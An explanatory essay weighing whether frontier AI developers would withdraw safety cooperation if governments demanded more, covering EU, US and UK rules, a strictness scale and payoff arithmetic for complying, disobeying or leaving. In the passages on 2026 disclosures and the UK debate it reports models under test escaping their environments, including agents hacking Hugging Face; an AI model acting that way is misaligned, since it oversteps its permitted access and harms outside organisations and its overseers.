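# Would frontier AI developers stop cooperating if safety demands were stricter?

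## Developers, safety demands and forms of cooperation

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to take various safety measures, and the companies have agreed to many of them. Some advocates and officials think governments should ask only for what the companies will accept, partly because they fear that developers would stop cooperating on safety if governments asked for much more than they now accept. This prediction is the withdrawal claim. Regulators choosing between a modest request and a demanding one have to judge whether it is right.

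OpenAI's public statements can be cited for either answer. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported Altman saying that the company could "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. On 11 July 2025, after the Act had become law, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act. The announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, made signing conditional on the AI Board of member-state representatives approving the text. Among leading developers, only France's Mistral AI had agreed to sign earlier, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Lawmakers rewrote the Act between Altman's warning and the 2025 announcement, so the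 two were not responses to the same demand.

### The developers and what governments want from them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In practice, the term covers OpenAI, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). SpaceX appears on some recent White House lists because it has owned xAI since February 2026. The group's boundary is unclear because Microsoft signs testing agreements alongside these companies, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, signed the White House accord of September 2026.

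Laws need a more precise threshold than "most capable". The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 instead compared new models with existing ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company had no obligations for a new model that only matched its rivals'. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

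Governments first of all want these companies to tell them what a new model can do, which dangers the company tested for, and what has gone wrong. The companies hold most of this information, since officials who use the public product learn little about how the model behaved in development. The need for it became clearer in 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached beyond their test environments, in Anthropic's case into other organizations' systems.

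Governments also want access to models, so that their own specialists can examine them instead of trusting the company's account. They want safeguards, such as filters that stop a model from helping with weapons, or protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Some governments want the power to delay or forbid a release.

### The strictness scale

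These demands differ in how much control the developer gives up. Four levels, from mildest to strictest, make up the strictness scale.

1. Publish your own policy. The developer writes down what it will do about dangerous models and makes the document public, but decides for itself what goes in. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to publish frameworks naming the risks they would regard as intolerable and the steps they would take to stay below them.
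2. Report to an authority. The developer has to tell a public body things it might prefer to keep to itself. Under California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
3. Submit to outside testing. People who do not work for the developer examine the model. Several developers have agreements of this kind with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department.
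4. Let an authority delay or block a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. A licensing system would belong on this level too. Altman proposed one to the US Congress in May 2023, eight days before the remark about Europe: a federal agency that would license the most powerful systems and could take the license away.

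The scale doesn't show whether a demand is legally required, which varies independently of how strict it is. SB 53 is law but requires nothing stricter than reporting, while CAISI's testing is stricter and no statute requires developers to accept it. Demands at the same level can also differ considerably. The White House accord and CAISI's program both count as outside testing, but under the accord the company hires the auditor who checks its safety controls, whereas CAISI's testers answer to the government.

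### The main instruments

Most real instruments combine several kinds of demand. The last column of the table gives the highest level each instrument reaches on the strictness scale.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | What it asks | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | No | Test models internally and with outsiders, share information on risks, protect model weights | 3 |
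| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | No | Publish a framework with limits on severe risks | 1 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Adopted 2024; duties from August 2025 | Yes | Document models, evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, accept Commission inspection | 4 |
| US federal pre-deployment testing | From August 2024 | No | Give government testers early access to models | 3 |
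| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | No, but it serves to show compliance with the Act | Follow 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | 3 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | 2 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 2 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | No | Set up internal controls, check them, hire an outside auditor, give a board committee oversight | 3 |

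Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the 2023 commitments in July of that year. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments range from red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its dangers) to research on society's greatest challenges. According to Wang and colleagues, the signatories meant the commitments to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

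*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how the EU AI Act sets high-level legal duties and the Code of Practice gives non-binding guidance on how to carry them out. Every provider of a general-purpose model must, for instance, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure against attack. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission begins enforcing them one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

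The American laws in the table are state laws, because Congress has passed no equivalent. They may not keep their present form. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a draft bipartisan bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Responsible scaling policies and pre-deployment testing

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published promise to add safeguards, or pause, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic coined the name and published the first one in September 2023. The company chooses the dangers it considers gravest, usually help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For each danger it describes a threshold, such as a model that could give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It tests its models against the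 thresholds during development. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have the matching safeguards in place before going further. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards around a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from 2023, and OpenAI presents the revision of April 2025 as part of keeping its Seoul promise. A responsible scaling policy by itself is on the lowest level of the strictness scale, because the developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy.

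Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model by a government or other outside body before its release. In the United States, CAISI does most of this work for the government. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would mostly show how well the refusals work,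 rather than what the model could do for someone who got past them. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

These agreements give CAISI no veto. NIST, its parent agency, says they are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and inform the government about what AI can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, through which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting that August agreed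 to the resulting framework. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what the companies accepted.

### Voluntary cooperation and legal compliance

Cooperation, in the broad sense, is anything a developer does for safety at the request of a government or outside body, whether or not a law requires it. Submitting a model to CAISI and filing an incident report required by California law both count, but a developer would break the law only if it stopped filing the reports.

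A developer that stops doing something voluntary breaks no law. It may get bad publicity or damage its relations with officials, but it faces no fine and keeps its customers. It can also stop without saying so. Wang and colleagues note that under voluntary measures a company can decline to take part, claim to take part and do nothing, keep only some of its promises, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments. The accord of September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirements, and Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding".

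Legal duties last as long as the developer does business in the jurisdiction. The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, so moving an office out of Brussels or Dublin does not end the duties. The developer can disobey and risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To be free of a duty, it has to give up business, either by leaving or by withholding. Leaving means ending all sales and operations in the jurisdiction, and withholding means staying but not offering a particular product or feature there. Withholding removes only the duties attached to that product or feature.

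Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet all its obligations under the AI Act and show its compliance some other way. The European Commission (2025), in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, promises signatories streamlined compliance, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

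Similar requests for pre-release testing can be voluntary or mandatory. A developer that refuses to let CAISI test a model before release faces no legal penalty. In Europe, the Commission can now evaluate a model before its release whether or not the developer agrees, and Stan notes that it can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information.

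## The argument for asking only for what developers will accept

The British government cannot examine a model against its developer's wishes. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, argued on the BBC against changing that. He said that a law on frontier AI might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He did not quantify this risk, and using it to justify a policy of modest requests would take further argument.

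### The four premises

1. Developers do useful things for safety that they could stop doing.
2. Whether they continue depends on how much governments and advocates ask of them.
3. They would stop at a level of demand below the one that advocates would otherwise press for.
4. The loss when they stopped would outweigh the gain from the stricter demand.

If all four hold, the best request is the strictest one that developers will still accept. The second and third premises make up the withdrawal claim, so someone can believe that claim and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think the present cooperation is worth little. Someone can also reject the withdrawal claim while valuing the cooperation highly. A company may let government specialists test its models because it wants their knowledge of biological weapons or fears the publicity of refusing, and it would still have either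 motive if officials asked for more.

The argument also depends on how strict a demand must be before developers stop cooperating. Suppose a developer would accept compulsory outside testing but would leave a country whose licensing system could block its models. The risk of withdrawal would then be a reason to avoid licensing, but not compulsory testing. Reynolds placed the threshold fairly low, at a legal duty to submit to testing, which several developers already do voluntarily.

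Simple arithmetic shows what the last premise requires. Let V be the value of the safety work that a developer does now, G the extra value if it also met the stricter demand, and p the probability that it would withdraw instead. Pressing for more is worthwhile when the expected gain, (1 − p) × G, exceeds the expected loss, p × V, which happens when p is smaller than G / (G + V). If the gain and the existing cooperation are worth the same, a government should press unless it thinks withdrawal is more likely than not. If the existing cooperation is worth four times the gain, it should press only when the chance of withdrawal is below one in five. The formula treats withdrawal as all or nothing, and nobody has measured V or G for any real demand. But it shows that the possibility of withdrawal cannot settle the matter without some estimate of how likely it is and what safety work would be lost.

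### What advocates of voluntary policies wrote in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, just after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, AI safety researchers argued over whether to support such policies or demand an immediate pause in AI development. The supporters were backing something that companies had shown they would accept, but the reasons they gave were different from the argument above.

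Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had been helping to get the policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if the decision were his alone, the world would pause immediately. He valued the policies because agreement that certain test results would justify a pause could unite people who disagreed about nearly everything else, including those who found the dangers far-fetched, those who expected safety research to keep up, and those who cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. He limited the request because he wanted a coalition that broad. He also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

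He did worry that a pause in some countries might send researchers to others, and that badly designed rules that relied on honesty might leave AI development to the people least worried about it. But he thought that an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good even without international enforcement, if the public broadly supported it. In this reasoning, he never suggested that companies would respond to a strict demand by dropping the safety work they already do.

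One critic objected to Karnofsky calling the policies a compromise, because they were a compromise only with people less worried than he was and offered nothing to people who were more worried. Karnofsky replied that, at the time, compromising with those who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. His judgement was about politics in 2023 and would change if public opinion changed.

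Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which was developing the idea of responsible scaling policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that the public should insist on more safety than companies would probably adopt voluntarily. He argued that governments sharing his view of the risk should already be imposing rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring better information security before a developer trains a larger model. He supported voluntary policies because he expected them to make regulation easier, by giving legislators working examples and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions may be necessary. If he had expected them to make regulation harder, he would have had "significant reservations" about them.

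The closest Christiano came to claiming that developers would stop cooperating was his remark that a pause confined to the West might drive AI development into laxer jurisdictions. His worry was about where companies and researchers would work. It applies to a halt on large training runs, which is one of the strictest demands, and he described the overall effect of such a pause as ambiguous.

A comment beneath the post described a real way that pressure could reduce cooperation. Its writer, who had helped draft the testing method in Anthropic's policy, feared that critics could accidentally teach companies to say and do as little as possible about safety. A company that publishes a policy gives critics something to attack, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this criticism. This can happen however strict the critics' demands are. The commenter suggested that critics of one company's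 policy also name the companies that have none and say that this is worse, which they can do without weakening their demands.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on the company's policy, argued that companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they will agree today to conditions that will restrict them only when models become more powerful. Under this plan, governments could then turn the voluntary conditions into law, ideally in a stronger form. The argument lends some support to the idea that the size of a request affects whether companies agree to it, but none to the idea that they would abandon existing commitments if a legislature went further, since the plan depended on legislatures doing so. A supporter of an immediate pause replied that a company deciding for itself when to stop faces the same competitive pressure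 that drives it to build larger models, so limits should come from outside.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought with moderate confidence that a public campaign for a pause would do harm, because AI companies would put their effort into looking good to the public. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the existing safety teams. He thought the best research on making AI systems do what people intend took place inside these companies and was hard to explain to outsiders, so it would suffer most. People can confuse this worry with the withdrawal claim, but here the companies would keep cooperating and might even spend more on safety. They would spend it on the wrong things, and a count of signed agreements and submitted models would not reveal the damage.

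Shah objected to one method of applying pressure but supported a demand at the top of the strictness scale. He favoured regulations that would stop a developer from improving its models once they passed a danger threshold, until it could show that the risk would not arise. He also supported lobbying policymakers directly and was fairly optimistic that governments could enforce significant rules.

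### Britain's voluntary arrangement

Unlike these researchers, British officials have directly linked stricter demands to a loss of access. Britain also has a good deal to lose, because it based its oversight of frontier models on developers' consent earlier than other governments did and has relied on it ever since.

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the UK government early access to their models for safety research. The government set up the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper, justifies the institute on the grounds that people could use advanced AI to erode public safety or threaten international security, and that the technology could concentrate unaccountable power. The institute tests leading models before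 and after release and works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. No statute requires developers to take part.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate AI, and after winning the election it began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper prepared with people from industry, universities and civil society, cites press reports that the bill would make AI companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

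The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, supported both steps but opposed giving the safety institute regulatory powers. It argued that the safety institute's influence came from technical expertise and a productive relationship with industry, and that becoming a regulator would undermine its trusted position. This is weaker than the claim that developers would withdraw, because the objection was to combining two jobs in one body. The Tony Blair Institute accepted binding duties for developers and the possibility that Britain would eventually need a regulator, which it wanted to keep separate from the safety institute. The campaign group ControlAI instead proposed making the safety institute an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

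The government's plan stayed close to the voluntary model. Replying to the Commons science committee, ministers agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. They also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. The consultation did not lead to a bill. More than two years after the Tony Blair Institute's paper, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

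Pressure on ministers grew during 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons exchange on 20 May in which an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient. The minister pointed to existing rules that apply where people use AI, and to new powers over chatbots. Rules on the use of AI govern what a bank or a hospital may do with a model, but they don't require its developer to show anyone anything before release.

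In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their limits during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). One of the committee's members had earlier asked witnesses about critics' accusation that the government's AI strategy favoured innovation over effective regulation, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

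The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made no commitment either way. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The missing measures span most of the strictness scale, from mandatory incident reporting, through a statutory power to obtain models, to a power to halt a release. A prediction that developers would leave over "regulation" does not distinguish between these measures, though filing an incident report would cost a company far less than a ban.

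On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that Britain would pursue an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while it chairs the G20 in 2027. He proposed four principles for it: humans must be able to control AI systems and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the technology must serve good purposes. At home, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and is offering them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but they can decline it.

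### Two kinds of access

Reynolds's interview came a week later. The day before it, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for independent evaluation of models before release to become an established requirement. Metreweli compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Both were near the top of the same government and worried about security, but they reached opposite conclusions about testing.

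Reynolds was worried that Britain could lose access to the models. British organisations mostly rent advanced AI from foreign companies through subscriptions and cloud services, and Reynolds argued that a law intended to restrain development could leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself. This would happen if a developer left Britain or withheld its newest model there.

Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Companies could withdraw this access without giving up any British customers. The institute's tests are most useful before a model is released anywhere in the world. A British law can attach conditions to sales in Britain, but it would struggle to compel an American company to hand over a model before launching it in the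 United States. The company could obey the law by launching at home, submitting the model to British testers afterwards and selling it in Britain some weeks later, but the institute would no longer get to test the model before its first release.

The fear of losing early access is more plausible than the fear of losing the models, because a developer would give up revenue by leaving Britain but would save itself some trouble if it stopped sharing unreleased models with the institute. Whether leaving would ever be profitable depends on the company's own costs. A government could reduce the risk to early access by offering something in return, such as letting tests done before an American launch count towards British requirements.

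### Why the bill did not appear

Fear of losing access is one possible explanation for the missing bill, but the evidence for it comes late. The statements from Reynolds and the unnamed officials date from December 2026, when the bill was already long overdue. The Tony Blair Institute's paper shows that people close to the debate worried about the relationship with industry in September 2024, while ministers were still drafting. But the paper supported legislation, so that worry does not explain why none came.

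The better-supported explanation for the bill's delay in 2025 is that ministers wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration. British newspapers reported this in February of that year, citing Labour sources. The administration was hostile to foreign rules on American technology companies, as its later complaint about the EU's Code of Practice showed. Ministers who wanted good relations with Washington therefore had reason to hold back even if every developer had been happy to comply.

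Burnham's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026 complicates this explanation. He said he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, hours after Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein the technology in. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described the two as on a collision course. By then the government was willing to disagree with Washington in public but still not willing to legislate alone, which fits Reynolds's statement that no single country could pass such a law. The two explanations also overlap, because a country that quarrels with Washington might lose access through a decision by the US government rather than by the developers.

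There are other accounts of why the UK's AI bill was delayed. In *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), the digital rights campaigners at the Open Rights Group wrote that the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, had given in to pressure from large technology companies and pursued growth. Onwurah's letter shows that MPs were also concerned about closeness to the industry. She objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing a public research agency after taking a senior job at Anthropic. Her complaint was about conflicts of interest, and it doesn't show that Anthropic delayed a bill. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Such disagreement can hold up a bill without outside pressure.

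The evidence suggests that the main reason for the first delay was alignment with Washington, and that the justification in late 2026 combined worries about access with a preference for international rules. This evidence is thin, because it consists of press reports and reasons that politicians gave in public. Business Quarter's account of the Reynolds interview does not name any developer that had threatened to pull its models out of Britain.

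### Objections and replies

Critics of the voluntary approach question how much the cooperation is worth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable, but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap matters most, because an outside check adds little if the company can overrule it. Companies can also limit what the public learns. While questioning Burnham, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

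Defenders can reply that the cooperation produces information now, while a law produces none until it takes effect. The institute recently found, for example, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. Defenders can add that testers learn more when a company's engineers explain how a model behaves and supply a version with reduced safeguards, and that an unwilling company could meet a legal duty with much less. These arguments are strongest for help that is difficult to write into law, and much weaker for incident reports, which a legislature can define and require.

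Cooperation may also depend less on the size of the request than the argument assumes. Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the four principles. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly with leading figures at the companies, including Anthropic, and that some had told him intervention was needed. That sounds like support rather than a threat to withdraw, but it is weak evidence, because people aren't bound by what they say in private and "intervention" might mean an international agreement that also binds a company's rivals. A company could sincerely want that and still resist a British law that applied only to sales in Britain. Companies have also failed to keep voluntary promises when nobody was asking for more, which suggests that modest requests don't secure cooperation either.

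A more practical objection is that nobody knows where the breaking point is. Officials can find it only by asking for something that developers refuse. A government that only ever asks for what they accept will therefore never learn whether it could have had more, and its caution will seem justified every year. Companies also have an incentive to make the breaking point look close. But asking for too much may be hard to undo, because a company that has stopped sharing unreleased models has little reason to start again. This is a good argument for moving in stages. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a staged approach for the British bill, suggesting that the government implement it incrementally and leave technical details to expert bodies so that it could adjust as it learned.

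Moving in stages also suits the demand that Reynolds rejected. Several developers already submit models for testing voluntarily, so a duty to continue would add little to the cost of the tests, but it would remove the developer's freedom to stop. If a company would leave over this, it would have to be objecting to legal liability, the precedent for other countries, or the loss of that freedom, rather than to the testing itself. If companies value the freedom to stop so highly, the case for relying on voluntary access is weaker. A defender could answer that precedent is a reasonable concern, because a company that accepts a British test may face dozens of national tests with different methods and timetables. The common international standards that Burnham prefers would address that problem, but they would require waiting for other governments.

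Reynolds's case also depends on how the losses compare with the gains. The danger from AI-assisted attacks increases both, because it raises the value of having the best models for defence and of knowing what new models can do before attackers get them. Burnham told MPs that British organisations had reported more such attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as adding that forcing rules on companies by law is not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away". That is a fair point about what a British law could achieve, and it lowers G in the formula above, but it has no bearing on whether companies would leave. According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

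A further objection is that if a request has to suit every developer, the least willing one sets the standard. Suppose that of five developers, three would accept outside testing, one would go no further than reporting incidents, and one would only publish its own policy. A standard that all five accept is a published policy, even though a majority would have agreed to much more. Each company also has a reason to appear more reluctant than it is, because reluctance lowers the standard. A cautious developer gains nothing from its caution, and may find testing harder to justify to its investors when rivals skip it.

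Governments can partly avoid this by making separate agreements, as the American testing centre CAISI does. Each developer then accepts as much as it is willing to, and a reluctant one reduces only its own contribution. But a developer that declines what most of its rivals have joined then releases models without the delay or scrutiny, and its models may be the ones that most need testing. Hubinger saw voluntary commitments as the solution. He argued that once most companies have committed, governments can easily compel the rest, because the demand is familiar and most of the industry already meets it.

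That reply depends on governments taking the second step. Karnofsky recognised that they might treat voluntary policies as enough, and he judged the risk worth taking. He expected the companies' own standards to become the minimum where regulation had strong political support, and he thought voluntary standards were better than nothing elsewhere. Britain fits neither case well. Its governing party had promised regulation, its ministers had planned to turn the companies' existing commitments into law, and two parliamentary committees had asked for legislation within ten weeks of each other. But at the end of 2026 Britain still relied entirely on voluntary access to test frontier models, and a minister was citing the risk of losing that access as a reason to keep the system as it was.

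## When a threat to withdraw is credible

A threat to withdraw is credible when the company would gain by carrying it out after the government had refused its demand. Reynolds's warning about losing access is therefore a reason for caution only if companies would gain by withdrawing once Britain had passed its law. Companies can easily make threats, so a threat alone is weak evidence that they would withdraw. Officials have to work out what companies would choose after the law passed, which depends on how they would withdraw.

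### Five forms of withdrawal

Even leaving a market, the most complete form of withdrawal, may not free a developer from all of that market's rules, because customers can still use its model's output there. Suppose a developer closes its European business, but an American insurer keeps using the developer's chatbot to write letters to policyholders in Spain. According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the EU AI Act also covers companies outside the EU that provide or use AI systems whose output people use inside it. The insurer could still have duties under the Act, and so could the developer, because a chatbot is a finished system and not only a model.

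A developer can instead withhold one product and keep selling the rest, but it may still owe the duties attached to the model it withholds. For example, it might offer Europeans only last year's model while using its newest one internally to run the service they pay for. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's rules can also apply to a model used only internally if the process it is used for is essential to a product the company supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

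Refusing to sign means declining a voluntary instrument, such as the EU's Code of Practice, while staying in the market. A company that signs a code's safety chapter but not its copyright chapter counts as a signatory on safety, even if a newspaper lists it among the refusers.

A developer ends voluntary access when it stops giving outside testers something the law doesn't require it to give. Suppose a company that used to send its models to the American testing centre CAISI weeks before release sends the next one on the morning of the launch. The agreement remains in force and the testers receive the model, but they can no longer find a problem before the public does. It makes sense to count this as ending access, because the time before release made the access useful.

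Finally, a developer can comply in form while sharing less. It files every report on time, makes each one as short as the law allows, and tells its engineers to stop taking informal calls from officials. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine these developers for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Leaving out a test result that the Commission asked for is therefore an offence, but keeping quiet about a worrying result that nobody knew to ask for may be lawful, so the regulator's protection depends on how well it already understands the model.

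Only the first two forms of withdrawal reduce the developer's sales. The developer can also keep selling and disobey the law, either openly or by reading a duty narrowly, missing deadlines and contesting each request in court.

### The payoffs from a law

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how companies would respond to the draft AI Act of 2021. In their account, a multinational first decides whether the European market is still worth staying in. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for Europe. A large market and customers who keep buying after a price rise make staying more likely. Siegmann and Anderljung count a regulator's capacity to punish non-compliance among the factors that matter, but their decision tree leaves out the option of disobeying, and including it would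 change the analysis considerably.

Take one company and one law, and compare a year's profit under each choice:

- complying yields M − C
- disobeying yields M − pF
- leaving yields −S + G

M is the profit the company earns in that market, and C is what compliance costs it. The chance of a fine is p, and F is the size of the fine. S is what the company loses elsewhere by leaving, for example when an international bank wants one supplier for all its offices. G is the bargaining gain, such as a weaker law or fewer copies of it in other countries. (The letters p and G had other meanings in the formula for pressing developers harder.)

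The following figures are invented. A developer has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros and makes a fifth of its sales in the EU at a margin of 30%, so M is 1,200 million euros. The fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or 600 million euros, and the chance of being fined is 10%. S and G are zero.

| Cost of complying (€ million) | Profit from complying | Profit from disobeying | Profit from leaving |
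|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,150 | 1,140 | 0 |
| 300 | 900 | 1,140 | 0 |
| 1,300 | −100 | 1,140 | 0 |

When compliance is cheap, the company complies, though it gains only 10 million by doing so. When compliance costs 300 million, disobeying is more profitable unless the chance of a fine exceeds 50%. Leaving is better than complying only when compliance costs more than 1,200 million, which is 30% of the company's European sales. Even then, disobeying is better than leaving, because the company would still keep 600 million after paying the full fine. At a 30% profit margin, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover can exceed the profit from a market only if that market supplies less than a tenth of the company's worldwide sales. For a large market like the EU, the usual alternative to complying is therefore disobeying.

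The fine might be much smaller than 600 million, since 3% is a ceiling. The Commission must weigh how serious the offence was, how long it lasted and any promises the company made in a code of practice, and it must hear the company's side before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission typically imposed half the maximum, a company facing compliance costs of 300 million would gain nothing by complying, even if the fine were certain.

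Three things make disobeying less attractive. A company that breaks the law openly may lose customers who need a lawful supplier, such as banks and hospitals, a loss the formula leaves out. A frontier developer is also too conspicuous to count on going unnoticed. And the Commission's new power to restrict a model's access to the market, which Stan reported, puts M itself at risk. Suppose a company caught by the Commission pays the full fine and also loses a year's European profit. The expected cost of disobeying then rises from 60 million to 180 million, and a company with compliance costs of 300 million complies once its chance of being caught passes about 17%. In this example, the power to block sales deters the company more than the fine does.

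The size of C for a frontier developer is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung report the Commission's estimate that the 2021 draft would add 6–10% to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, and an earlier study's estimate of up to 17%. If the invented company spent 5 billion euros a year on development and the same percentages applied, it would pay between 300 million and 850 million euros. That is too little to make leaving profitable, but enough to make disobeying tempting. The estimates concern different duties and are probably too high for a frontier developer. The Commission assumed that companies were meeting none of the duties already, whereas a frontier developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities would pay only for the additional work.

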